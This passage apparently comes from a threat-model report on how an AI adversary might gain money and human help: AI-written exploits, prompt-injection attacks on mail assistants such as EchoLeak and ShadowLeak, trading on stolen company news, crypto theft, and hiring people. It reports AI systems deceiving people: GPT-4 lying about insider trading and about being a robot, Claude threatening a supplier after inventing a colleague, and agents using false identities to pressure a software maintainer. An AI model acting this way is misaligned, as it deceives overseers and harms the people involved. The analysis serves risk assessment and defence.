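Three months later he gave newer models a similar task. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra finished in three days with only occasional nudges, according to Hacktron's *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit*. It used about 2.1 billion tokens, compared with 2.3 billion for the older model, and passed much of the work to 74 copies of itself. Two other models got stuck, so he stopped them. The tests differed in several ways, but they suggest the newer model needed much less supervision for roughly the same amount of computation.

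ExploitBench, a benchmark from the security company Bugcrowd and Carnegie Mellon University, tested models on 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web page code. Mythos, with occasional human hints, gained full control in 21 cases and GPT-5.5 in two. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* (2026), David Brumley, Bugcrowd's chief AI and science officer, warned against assuming the same results on other kinds of software.

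Criminals have begun to use models for this work too. In May 2026 Google's threat researchers described a zero-day exploit that a criminal group had probably built with AI. It bypassed the second login check in a popular open-source tool for managing servers. The attackers also needed a valid username and password, so the exploit would not have got them in by itself and was not zero-click. Google alerted the tool's maker before the group could launch its planned mass campaign, according to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI*.

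Google inferred that AI was used because the code had textbook formatting, explanatory comments and an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, since a criminal could have found the flaw by hand and then asked a model to write the code. They also don't show how long the work took or what it cost.

### Assistants that read the mail

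An AI assistant that reads its owner's email gives attackers another way in. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, so a sentence in an email can act as a command. Planting such a sentence is called *prompt injection*.

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. An attacker could send an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for the assistant. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it could retrieve the email, even if the employee had never opened it, then follow the instructions and send confidential information to the attacker. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and said it knew of no attacks on customers.

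"Zero-click" is not quite accurate here, because somebody still had to use Copilot. But the company wants its staff to use the assistant, and no training course would treat doing so as a mistake. An assistant that sorts new mail automatically would remove even that step.

Other researchers soon found similar flaws. In September 2025 the company Radware described ShadowLeak, in which a malicious email could make ChatGPT's research agent leak data from a connected Gmail account. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer could not have spotted the leak on its own network. OpenAI fixed the problem and restricted the agent's use of web addresses. In January 2026 Radware reported that a new attack, ZombieAgent, got around the restriction, and OpenAI fixed that flaw too.

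These attacks require far less technical skill than FORCEDENTRY because the attacker writes in ordinary English and does not need to exploit a memory error. They also give the attacker less access. EchoLeak exposed only what Copilot could read and did not provide control of the employee's computer, though an attacker could do more through an assistant with permission to send messages or change files.

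The provider can fix such a flaw for every customer at once, without waiting for anyone to install an update. Until it does, the same centralisation exposes defenders to correlated failure, because one message may work against thousands of companies that use the same assistant.

### How an exploit loses its value

Every use of a zero-click exploit risks exposing it. Citizen Lab obtained FORCEDENTRY even though the exploit deleted its own attachment. If each use has a 1% chance of exposing an exploit, it lasts for 100 uses on average, so a buyer who paid $5 million has spent about $50,000 per target. At that price, governments tend to save exploits for people they consider important, such as dissidents, journalists and rival officials.

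If an exploit costs $40,000, as XBOW's did in AI use, the same calculation gives $400 per target, and far more people become worth attacking. An adversary could also stop worrying about exposure if it attacked all its targets at once. With a 1% risk of exposure per use, an exploit will almost certainly be discovered within 1,000 uses, but discovery matters little if all 1,000 happen in the same ten minutes. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat researchers, told Help Net Security that criminals already tend to use zero-days in fast mass campaigns because they struggle to keep the exploits secret for long.

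A mass attack would need an exploit that works reliably. The Chrome sandbox escape that earned $250,000 succeeded in 70 to 80% of attempts. If three independent stages each succeed 75% of the time, the whole chain works in only 42% of attempts, and failures may crash programs and leave records for defenders to find. Different phone models and software versions can also require different versions of the exploit.

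A security update protects only the devices that install it, and attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security updates for the Firefox browser, and it built working exploits from eight of them without help. From 21 updates to the core of Windows, it built eight exploit chains that gave an ordinary user full control. The weeks that organisations take to install updates therefore become more dangerous as models improve. Software makers can also use AI to produce fixes sooner, and Google has agents that write and review candidate fixes for Chrome.

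Phone makers can also reduce the amount of code that attackers can reach. Apple's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people at high risk, blocks most types of message attachment and some web features. Citizen Lab said that Lockdown Mode would have stopped BLASTPASS, and Apple agreed. Few people turn the setting on, because it makes a phone less convenient.

Programmers can prevent most memory errors in new code by writing it in languages such as Rust. Google reported that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024 as it moved new work to such languages. Newer chips can also catch many of the errors that remain in old code. Beer and Groß, quoted in Hasnain's *FORCEDENTRY*, expected attackers to respond by turning to logic flaws, like those in the FORCEDENTRY exploit's sandbox escape. The criminal zero-day that Google found was also a logic flaw, since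 the tool's developer had written an exception that contradicted the tool's own login rules. Language models may be well suited to finding such contradictions because they can compare what code does with what its programmers apparently meant.

### From one device to an organisation

Yossi Torati, a co-founder of A Security, told The Indian Express that an attacker could use the Zoom flaws to steal an employee's passwords and then move through the company's network. Zoom runs without administrator rights, so the attacker would start with roughly the employee's own access. For most employees, this includes their own mail and some shared files, but not the systems that manage everyone's accounts.

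Like any other intruder, the attacker then has to find more passwords, reach a second machine and avoid attention. An exploit that leaves no trace on the victim's screen doesn't hide these later steps from the company's monitoring software. A well-divided network can also keep the attacker from going deeper, as it did at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure.

Phones hold other data that an AI adversary might want, particularly private messages and the codes that confirm a login. With those, it could impersonate the owner or get into accounts that require more than a password. But hijacked phones, like hijacked home computers, would be little use for running more copies of a leading model.

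## Making money by trading on stolen information

A hacked mailbox or server may hold unpublished company news. Share prices often jump when a company publishes its results, so anyone who reads them a few hours early can trade first. In Karnofsky's scenario, AI systems make money through quantitative trading, which requires predicting prices better than professional firms do. Trading on stolen news takes much less skill, because the trader already knows what is about to be announced.

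### How early news becomes profit

Listed companies in the United States normally report their earnings every three months. Analysts publish forecasts beforehand, and the share price already roughly reflects them, so it moves mainly in response to the *earnings surprise*, the difference between the reported figure and the forecasts. Suppose a trader reads a stolen announcement of unexpectedly high earnings and buys 20,000 shares at $50 each. If the price rises 5% after publication, the trader can sell them for a profit of $50,000. If the news is bad, the trader can profit by *short selling*, which means borrowing shares, selling them immediately and buying them back after the price falls.

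Anyone trading on stolen information has to find unpublished news, judge which way it will move the price, trade through a funded brokerage account and withdraw the profit. An AI system would probably be better than a person at finding and judging the news, but it has little advantage in opening an account or withdrawing money.

| What the trader needs | What an AI system could do better | What would still hold it back |
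|---|---|---|
| Unpublished news | Break into more networks and search them sooner | Most company documents do not move the share price |
| Judgement of the price move | Compare many announcements with forecasts within minutes | Investors may react to something other than the earnings |
| Funded account | Little | Brokers check identities, and trading requires money to start with |
| Way to take out the profit | Little | Banks and brokers can question, delay or freeze a payment |

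Judgement matters because a wrong guess loses money. Suppose the trader puts an amount *Q* into a share whose price will rise or fall by a fraction *m*, and guesses the direction correctly with probability *p*. The average profit is

*Q* × *m* × (2*p* − 1).

If a trader puts $1 million into each trade and the share price moves 5%, the trader makes $50,000 per trade by always predicting the direction correctly, an average of $25,000 by being right 75% of the time, and nothing on average by being right half the time. Even a stolen announcement doesn't make the direction certain, since a company's shares can fall after it reports excellent earnings because it also warned about the coming year.

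### Four hacking cases

Most companies send an announcement to a newswire, which distributes press releases, several hours before publication. Between February 2010 and August 2015, two hackers in Ukraine stole about 150,000 unpublished releases from three newswires, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, in *Nine People Charged In Largest Known Computer Hacking And Securities Fraud Scheme*. They passed the releases to traders, who sent back "wish lists" of announcements and paid the hackers partly with a share of their profits.

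The traders sometimes had only minutes to act. On 1 May 2013, a newswire held one company's announcement for 36 minutes before publishing it. Ten minutes after the newswire received it, the traders began betting against the company's shares, and they made $511,000 when the price fell, according to the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2015).

The ring traded ahead of just over 800 of the stolen releases, or about one in 190. Faster reading might not have raised that number much. The ring stole an average of about 75 releases a day, which a few people could skim, and many press releases hardly affect a share price.

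Prosecutors counted about $30 million in illegal profits. The SEC put the total above $100 million because its case covered a much broader network of traders, according to Compliance Week. In February 2016 the SEC charged five more traders and four companies they owned over another $19.5 million, according to Fortune (2016). The SEC credited its success to new analytical tools that look for suspicious trading patterns. A court froze the defendants' assets on the day the SEC filed its complaint, and the next day the government seized 17 bank and brokerage accounts holding more than $6.5 million.

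The SEC later alleged that one of the two hackers, Oleksandr Ieremenko, also broke into its own systems. Companies file their official reports through the SEC's EDGAR system and can send test filings first to check that it will accept them. Some test filings contained real, unpublished earnings. Ieremenko and others took thousands of test filings in 2016, according to Nextgov's *SEC charges nine in 2016 EDGAR hack, insider trading scheme* (2019). The SEC (2019) alleged that the traders made at least $4.1 million.

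Vladislav Klyushin, who owned an IT company in Moscow, belonged to a group that hacked two firms that American companies use to file their reports. Between 2018 and 2020 the group invested $9 million and made nearly $100 million, according to The Moscow Times (2023). Klyushin made $34 million. The group traded so often on the results of those two firms' customers that the SEC put the odds of this happening by chance at less than one in a trillion, according to JURIST's *Russia national convicted for role in $90M hack-to-trade scheme* (2023).

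Swiss police arrested Klyushin in 2021, and a court in Boston sentenced him to nine years in prison in 2023. Less than a year later, the United States released him in a prisoner swap with Russia (MLex, *US SEC obtains final judgement against Russian hacker released in swap*, 2025).

The SEC (2024) alleges that Robert Westbrook, a British man, got into senior executives' accounts at five US companies by resetting their passwords, then traded before at least 14 earnings announcements. The alleged scheme did not require breaking into a newswire or filing firm. The SEC credited data analysis and cryptocurrency tracing for the case. In October 2025, before any court had tried the charges, a US judge refused to quash the request for his extradition, according to Bloomberg Law's *UK Man Accused of Hacking to Trade Loses Extradition Challenge* (2025).

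| Case | Period of trading | Announcements traded on | Profit | Average per announcement | Time from last trades to charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newswires (criminal case) | 2010–2015 | More than 800 | $30 million | About $37,000 | Almost none |
| EDGAR | May–October 2016 | At least 157 | $4.1 million | About $26,000 | 27 months |
| Klyushin | 2018–2020 | Hundreds | $93 million | Under $1 million | One to two years |
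| Westbrook (alleged) | January 2019–August 2020 | At least 14 | $3.75 million | About $268,000 | Four years |

Investigators uncovered these schemes, so they don't show how many others succeeded. Even a scheme that is eventually caught can run for months or years before anyone faces charges. The threat of prison deters people who hope to enjoy the money for the rest of their lives. It would matter less to an AI adversary that needed money for only six months, although any people helping it would still have reason to fear prison.

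### How quickly the market absorbed the stolen news

*Price Revelation from Insider Trading* (Akey, Grégoire and Martineau, 2019) used the newswire hacks to measure how much secret trading affects prices. It compared earnings announcements that the hackers could read with those they could not. Most companies use a single newswire, and the hackers could read one newswire's releases continuously from 2010 to 2013 but another's for only half of 2015.

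When the hackers had access, share prices reacted about 15% less to the announcement because they had already moved to reflect part of the news. This early movement appeared in the afternoon but not in the morning. That fits the hacking explanation, since companies usually sent their releases to the newswire in the late morning or early afternoon.

The researchers could not get a full list of the illegal trades, so their comparison covered every announcement the hackers might have read, including many on which nobody in the ring traded. They regard 15% as a lower bound, and the effect was probably larger for the shares the ring traded.

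Some of that effect came from people who had never seen a stolen release. Professional traders seem to have noticed the unusual activity and traded in the same direction. Dealers also widened their *spreads*, the gap between the prices at which they buy and sell, which made each further trade more expensive. An informed trader therefore reveals part of the secret by trading on it. Several common measures of market activity, including trading volume, also rose, though not all did.

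The ring preferred large companies that were followed by many analysts and whose shares were easy to sell, according to the University of Toronto's Rotman School. In the published version of the study, *Price revelation from insider trading* (2022), Akey and colleagues also used machine learning to analyse the wording of the announcements, and found that the traders had acted on both the numbers and the text. A language model could use both in every release as it arrived, and might be right more often than the ring's members, who were mostly amateur investors from the hackers' families and social circles.

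### What a trader could earn

Suppose investors trade $100 million of a company's shares on a normal day. A trader who takes a position worth 1% of that, or $1 million, makes $50,000 if the price moves 5% in the trader's favor. Doing this 200 times a year would make $10 million. The newswire and EDGAR traders averaged somewhat less per announcement, so the example is a little optimistic but not unreasonable.

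Finding 200 opportunities a year would take a lot of hacking. A company normally announces earnings four times a year, so a trader who relied on executives' email would need access to at least 50 companies. A newswire or filing firm holds news from hundreds of companies, which makes it a much better target and the most important place for defenders to protect.

The trader also needs $1 million to start with. Someone who began with $10,000, made 5% on every trade and reinvested everything would need 95 trades to reach $1 million, or nearly six months at 200 trades a year. An adversary would probably do better to get its starting money another way.

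Larger positions make more money, but the profit does not grow in proportion because the trader's own orders move the price. A common rule of thumb puts the average cost at

*σ* × √(*Q*/*V*),

where *σ* is the typical daily movement of the share price, *Q* is the size of the position and *V* is the value of the shares traded in a day. If the price typically moves 2% a day, the results are as follows.

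| Position | Share of a day's trading | Cost of moving the price | Profit from a 5% move |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1% | 0.2% | $48,000 |
| $10 million | 10% | 0.6% | $437,000 |
| $25 million | 25% | 1.0% | $1 million |
| $100 million | 100% | 2.0% | $3 million |

On these figures, trading on an enormous scale would still be profitable. But the rule describes orders spread over much of a day, and a trader with stolen news may not have that long. US stock markets are open for 390 minutes a day, so if investors traded evenly throughout, about $9.2 million of the shares would change hands in 36 minutes. A $1 million order would be 11% of that amount, and a $10 million order would exceed all of it. Dealers would raise their prices, other traders would join in, and the surge just before an announcement would be obvious in the trading record afterwards.

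An adversary can instead take modest positions in many companies. This avoids most of the cost of moving the price, but it requires more stolen news and leaves a longer record of well-timed trades.

### Reading each victim's data for its value

Criminals usually treat all their victims alike, as in most ransomware attacks, because studying each one would take too much human time. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that language models remove this limit by reading each victim's data and looking for whatever is worth most. They describe the value of an attack as

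(profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding and exploiting the flaw.

A model can raise the profit per victim without reducing the number of victims. It can also make flaws cheaper to find, so programs with few users become worth attacking.

Carlini and colleagues compared ways of finding passwords in half a million emails from Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. A conventional search tool found slightly more than 300, and just under 70% of its results were correct. A language model found more than 600, with over 95% correct. The conventional search cost $1.50, while the language models cost roughly $60 to $100.

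Researchers also gave a model each Enron employee's emails and asked it to describe the people that employee corresponded with. By combining clues from many messages, it correctly inferred that one trader was having an affair with a colleague. Another model analyzed 680 recordings of Enron's calls and meetings for up to $15. It found three conversations that clearly incriminated the company, including one about inventing a reason for an unscheduled shutdown, apparently to manipulate the energy supply.

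The researchers did not test trading, but information of this kind could move a share price. A model that can find evidence of an affair in someone's mail could presumably also find news of a secret merger or a failed drug trial. This ability would help someone in Westbrook's alleged position more than it would have helped the newswire ring, because an executive's important news is scattered among thousands of ordinary messages. A model could read those messages in minutes and keep checking for new ones.

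Models might do worse on a stranger's mailbox than they did on the Enron emails, which had been public for more than 20 years. Their training data may have included some of the emails or articles about them. Valuable material can also be very rare. Another model searched a million random images from the web and flagged 210 as potentially sensitive financial documents, but only 12 were. At about a cent an image, the search cost around $10,000, or more than $800 for each genuine document. But model prices have been falling quickly, and a hacked finance department would contain far more such documents than a random collection of images.

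Mistakes also cost more in trading than in the attacks the paper considers. Carlini and colleagues argue that if 10% of a criminal's attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that didn't exist, the criminal loses only 10% of the value. A trader who is wrong 10% of the time also loses money on those trades, so profit falls by 20% under the formula above.

An intruder who breaks into a listed company can profit from news of the breach even if they find no secrets, because they know about it before investors do, and often before the company does. Petrova (2021), in *First the Cyberattack Hits. Then the Insider Trading*, reports that trading in options, contracts whose value depends on a share price, rises before companies disclose that they have been attacked. The credit agency Equifax took more than a month to disclose a breach that jeopardised the data of up to 143 million people.

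### GPT-4 as a simulated trader

In 2023, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, ran the best-known experiment on insider trading by an AI model. OpenAI's GPT-4 played an investment manager at a fictional company that badly needed better results. A colleague told it about a merger that neither company had announced, and the scenario made clear that its managers disapproved of insider trading. GPT-4 traded on the tip anyway in roughly three-quarters of runs, and then usually gave its manager a false reason for the trade.

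The experiment showed that a leading model of 2023 would sometimes break a rule and hide it without being told to lie. How often it did so depended heavily on its instructions, which ranged from encouraging profit to strongly discouraging insider trading. The experiment provides little evidence about the model's trading skill, because the tip made it nearly obvious what to buy, and nobody measured whether the model could judge a real announcement or make money in a real market.

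Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that the experiment supplied the role, the pressure and the goal. GPT-4 may simply have continued a story about a dishonest trader. Apollo also generated the model's words partly at random, as is normal for chatbots, so a false statement in a single run does not prove that the model was more likely to produce it than the truth.

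Shkolnikov recreated part of the scenario with two openly available models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He told each model that it had already made the trade, then asked whether it had received secret information beforehand. He measured how strongly the model favoured "yes" or "no" before it answered, rather than counting its answers.

Both models leaned more towards concealment when the manager did not already know about the tip. The difference was 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen, which suggests that they were responding to whether a lie could work. But the effect was much larger with positively phrased questions (59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen) than with negatively phrased ones (8 and 1).

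He also compared models that had a goal and a reason to hide the tip with models that he had also told how to hide it. The explicit strategy raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, which weakens the case that such models would develop a deceptive plan themselves. That is less reassuring when a criminal gives the orders, because the criminal can provide the plan. The replication also did not let the models decide whether to make the trade, which was half of Apollo's experiment.

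### Why trading leaves evidence

An intruder who makes a mistake can often start again with a new victim, but a trader has to put every trade through a broker, and the records last for years. Investigators can look for accounts that profited from one announcement, then check whether the same accounts profited from many others.

A simpler example shows how the calculation against Klyushin's group works. Suppose one newswire handles 40% of all earnings announcements. An honest trader with no preference for its customers would choose one of them about 40% of the time, so the chance that 20 trades in a row would all involve its customers is 0.4<sup>20</sup>, or about one in 90 million. A trader with a normal income and a few lucky guesses can go unnoticed, but someone who trades successfully on 200 stolen announcements a year adds to the evidence with each trade.

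Copying the AI does not solve this problem. A thousand copies that read the same stolen documents would tend to choose the same shares at the same time, which could link accounts that otherwise appear unrelated. The adversary would also have to withdraw the profits from accounts whose owners have passed an identity check. Models had trouble with such checks in the UK AI Security Institute's self-replication tests, so an adversary would probably need people to hold accounts for it. Any of those people could keep the money or talk to the police.

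Authorities also pursue fairly small schemes. In July 2026 a Brooklyn man received a 27-month sentence for insider trading worth $2.3 million in the shares of 13 companies, according to BKReader's *Brooklyn Man Sent to Prison For Insider Trading*. That is less than a quarter of the $10 million in the example, and size is only one of the things that might attract a regulator's attention.

Freezing an account can stop a scheme faster than a criminal case can. A broker or a court can block the money before investigators know who controls it. This deprives the adversary of the profit and the capital for its next trade, but doesn't recover money it has already spent.

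Another test by Carlini and colleagues shows how little technical skill matters at this point. A model navigated a large bank's website and entered a $500 transfer, using about $3 worth of AI. The bank asks for a second confirmation before sending money to a new recipient, so the same attack on a real customer would have failed without that confirmation.

### Prediction markets and cryptocurrency

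On a prediction market, people bet on events such as elections. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so a stolen secret can be worth far more there than in the stock market. A contract bought for eight cents pays 12.5 times the stake if the event happens, whereas a 5% move in a share price returns 5%. In January 2026 an anonymous account on the prediction market Polymarket reportedly turned just over $30,000 into more than $400,000. It had bet that Nicolás Maduro would lose power in Venezuela, shortly before US forces captured him. The bet attracted attention within days, and many prediction markets are too small for anyone to make such a profit often.

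Stealing cryptocurrency is more direct, because the thief doesn't have to predict a price. Anyone with the secret key to a wallet can send its contents elsewhere, and no bank can reverse the transfer. In February 2025, hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, an amount the trader in the earlier example would need 150 years to make.

Ordinary criminals steal much smaller amounts, often by deceiving the owner. A Brooklyn man sentenced in 2026 stole nearly $16 million from nearly 100 people (BKReader, *Sheepshead Bay Man Sentenced For Stealing Nearly $16M in Cryptocurrency*), an average of about $160,000 each. That is more than three times what the example trader makes on an announcement. Another group used phishing text messages to hack at least a dozen companies and stole at least $8 million in virtual currency from individuals (U.S. Attorney's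 Office, Central District of California, *British National Pleads Guilty to Hacking into Companies*). Much of this work is writing convincing messages, which an AI system could do for thousands of potential victims at once.

Stolen cryptocurrency can be hard to spend. Most cryptocurrencies record every transfer on a public ledger, so investigators can follow the money, and exchanges can freeze it when someone tries to convert it into dollars. But some suppliers accept cryptocurrency directly, so an AI adversary might be able to rent servers or pay a helper without a bank account. Profits from shares, by contrast, start out in a brokerage account that belongs to an identified person or company.

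## Paying people to do what software cannot

An AI adversary with money can pay people to do what it can't, such as pass the identity check for a brokerage account or carry a parcel. Criminals and intelligence services already find such helpers online, often without meeting them, and since February 2026 there has been a website for AI agents to hire people.

### What hired people supply

Most obviously, a hired person can do physical tasks, such as collecting a package or plugging in a computer. Sometimes the adversary only needs someone in a particular place, because a company will send a work laptop only to an address in its own country or a photograph has to be taken on a certain street. Other jobs involve passing a check meant for humans, such as a video call in which an applicant holds up a passport.

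A legal identity is harder to do without. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that an AI agent has none, so when it posts a job and a person accepts, the contract has to belong to somebody else. That could be the agent's developer, the account's owner or the website. Leases and bank accounts raise the same problem. An AI system working for a criminal can use the criminal's name or one the criminal has stolen, but a system acting on its own has to steal a name or find somebody willing to lend one.

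Trust usually takes the longest to obtain. A long-standing colleague or a volunteer who maintains widely used software can do things a stranger can't, because other people no longer check everything they do.

### Who knows what

How much a helper can do depends on what the helper knows. *Deceived workers* believe that a person has hired them. *Contractors* know that they work for an AI system but not what the job is for. *Allies* know both things and help anyway.

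| Helper | Suitable work | Main weakness for the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Deceived worker | Small jobs that look ordinary, such as errands and phone calls | May discover the deception and report it |
| Contractor | Similar jobs, with no need to invent a human employer | May ask what the job is for, and cannot adapt it to an unknown purpose |
| Ally | Long-term work that needs judgement, such as renting a building for servers | Can reveal the whole plan |

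A deceived worker may still know that the job is illegal. Someone who sets fire to a warehouse for a stranger on a messaging app knows that this is a crime, but may be wrong about who ordered it. Many people who now help criminals would be in this position if an AI system replaced the person giving the orders.

Karnofsky's scenario depends mainly on allies. He suggested in Cold Takes that AI systems could pay them with inventions and advice on making money, or threaten political leaders and the heads of AI companies into co-operating. Some people might also help out of attachment. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users complained that they had lost a friend, and the company soon restored the model for paying customers. Those users broke no law and the model did not organise them, so this is only weak evidence that people would take risks for an AI system.

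### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

The best-known case of an AI system hiring someone comes from tests that researchers at the Alignment Research Center ran on GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. GPT-4 claimed to be a person with poor eyesight, and a worker on TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for odd jobs, then solved a CAPTCHA for it. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to keep software out of websites. The center's evaluation team later became METR, whose *The TaskRabbit example* gives most of the exchange.

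The researchers gave the model more help than that summary describes. In the prompt, they told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs, named a service that solves them for a fee, and told it to hire a human to open an account there. They gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name, a phone number and a debit card with $250 on it. The model could not use a web browser, so a researcher followed its instructions to type and click, described each page to it in text, and made allowances when an instruction was unclear.

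GPT-4 wrote the job description, offered $20 and picked a worker, who opened the account within about 20 minutes of saying hello. But when the model tried to log in, the website showed it another CAPTCHA. GPT-4 planned to pass the puzzle to another copy of itself, which could not have solved it either. A researcher replaced this plan with a sentence saying that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. After this hint, the model sent the worker a screenshot.

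A second CAPTCHA followed, and the worker asked, apparently as a joke, whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse. The prompt did not tell it to lie about being an AI, although it did supply a false name. The worker accepted the excuse and sent the answer five minutes later. The model then left a five-star review and a 10% tip on a bill of about $29. By the time it returned to the login page, the CAPTCHA had expired, and the researcher ended the test before the model got into the account it had paid for.

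The test is reasonable evidence that a worker may accept a weak excuse from a polite customer who pays. It is much weaker evidence that GPT-4 could have hired anyone without help, because the researchers supplied the idea, the money and one crucial step. Models can now look at images and operate a browser themselves, so an agent in 2026 would need far less of that help. It would still have to wait for the worker, who in the test sent the CAPTCHA solution 14 minutes after the first request for it.

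### A marketplace for agents

In February 2026 a website called RentAHuman opened to let agents hire people routinely. An agent can search the profiles, post a job, choose a worker and arrange payment without using the web page. A third party holds the customer's money in escrow until the customer approves the work. Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains* reports that the site adds an 18% fee and that its terms make the person or company behind an agent responsible for what the agent does.

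*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) reports a median price of $25 per worker. At that price, the $50,000 that the trader in the earlier example made from one stolen announcement would pay for about 1,700 jobs, including the fee. Applicants seem plentiful, since the site advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but the site does not publish how many jobs people have finished or how much they have earned.

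The available figures suggest that very few people were hired at first. The 303 listings that Mehta and Deshkumar collected on 20 February had places for 12,049 workers, because a single listing can have hundreds of places for the same small task. Their paper gives inconsistent figures for the places filled. It reports 295, which would be 2.4%, but also an overall rate of 0.8%. Customers had marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those showed no worker hired. One of the researchers applied for a job, followed an Instagram page as the listing required and sent proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid.

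About a third of the listings came through channels intended for software. A person can use those channels too, but one account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds, which would be fast for somebody typing. The site's records listed the customer as human for 300 of the 303 listings, including all those from the software channels. Workers therefore could not reliably tell whether their employer was an AI, even on a website that advertises AI employers.

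A later sample suggests that agents played a smaller part. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 981 listings from 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. Customers had already cancelled 531. Of the 779 that described a real task, 676 were labelled "human" and 72 "agent" or "bot", and those 72 came from only 20 customer names. The labels come from customers or the websites, so they may be wrong in either direction. YeckehZaare did not know whether anyone did the work or was paid.

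The site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, also says that people who run or use agents post most of the jobs, according to iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas*. In one job, a Hungarian artist paid somebody $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job". Four people who had offered their services on the site said that no AI had ever hired them, and one of them said he had not been paid for some of his work. In *Hire a human*, Pérez Colomé (2026) called the site's success symbolic for now.

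A *WIRED* reporter who offered himself for hire to AI agents at $5 an hour earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. An agent called Adi did offer him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic's office. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours, which he found off-putting.

Some of the listings would still be useful to an adversary. Mehta and Deshkumar found customers who wanted email accounts opened in bulk, and one who wanted someone to impersonate another person in job interviews for $60 an hour. An automated system posted seven jobs for workers to phone an organisation and send the answers to a web address, where software could collect them. Another agent posted a job that involved handing an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. A worker could make the phone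 call or the delivery without learning what it was for.

YeckehZaare found that nearly half of the real tasks required action in the physical world and 31% required something that identified the worker. An adversary could require this information to learn who it was dealing with, or to collect identities for other purposes.

### Agents as managers

A business needs the same people to come back every day, so an agent that runs one has to manage staff as well as hire them. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude ordered stock, set prices and asked Andon Labs employees to fill the shelves for an hourly fee. The shop lost money, partly because customers could talk Claude into discounts. Claude also described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not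 exist. When a real employee told Claude this, Claude threatened to switch to another restocking service.

Andon Labs went further in 2026, when it gave an agent called Luna a shop to run in San Francisco. Luna advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and chose whom to hire, but Andon Labs was their legal employer. In a description published by its investor Y Combinator, RentAHuman says it is running its own live trials, including an AI-managed laundromat. The description gives no results, and a start-up has reason to make its trials sound promising.

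In both shops, a company stood behind the agent and handled whatever required a legal identity. An AI adversary acting alone would need that support from an ally, or a false identity good enough to satisfy a landlord and a bank. Mistakes in managing staff would also matter more. Claude's imaginary colleague did Andon Labs little harm, but employees who received messages like Claude's from an unknown employer might start asking who that employer was.

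### Putting pressure on a software maintainer

Some people have access that an adversary cannot get by hiring someone from a marketplace. The maintainer of an open-source program, whose code anyone may read and reuse, decides which changes reach everyone who installs it. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had used false identities to pressure such a maintainer, who did not give in.

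Earlier in the year, another agent published an article attacking a software engineer who had rejected its code. Krueger (2026), an AI researcher who campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, describes the case in the opinion piece *Rogue AI is already here*. Such an attack might frighten a volunteer into giving in, but it also warns other maintainers.

Human attackers have succeeded with more patience. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that its volunteer maintainer was too slow and urged him to accept help. He eventually let Jia Tan publish new versions, and in February 2024 Jia Tan released one with a hidden way into servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it about five weeks later after noticing that logins took half a second longer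 than usual. Few systems had installed that version by then.

That operation took more than two years and reached one project. An AI adversary could maintain hundreds of helpful identities at once, at little cost each. The identities would still need time to earn trust, and if copies of one model wrote all their messages, their similar style could expose them all at once.

### How well AI systems persuade

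The preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reports that AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money.

The donations are stronger evidence than questionnaire answers, because participants gave something up when they agreed. But donating is legal and quick. Someone who agrees to receive stolen money for a stranger takes on a risk that lasts for years, and has time to reconsider or ask a friend. People in an experiment also expect a conversation, whereas the target of a criminal recruiter can delete the message.

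If the advantage did carry over to recruitment, it would reduce the risk of exposure as well as the effort of recruiting people. Suppose an adversary approaches strangers one at a time, 1% of them agree to help, and 1% of those who refuse report it. The chance that somebody reports it before anyone agrees is then about 50%. If three times as many people agree, the chance falls to about 24%.

### Strangers who did part of a harmful plan

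Criminals and governments have already hired strangers to do such work. As far as anyone knows, people gave the orders in the cases below. But the helpers typically saw only a name on a screen, and an AI system could probably have written the same messages.

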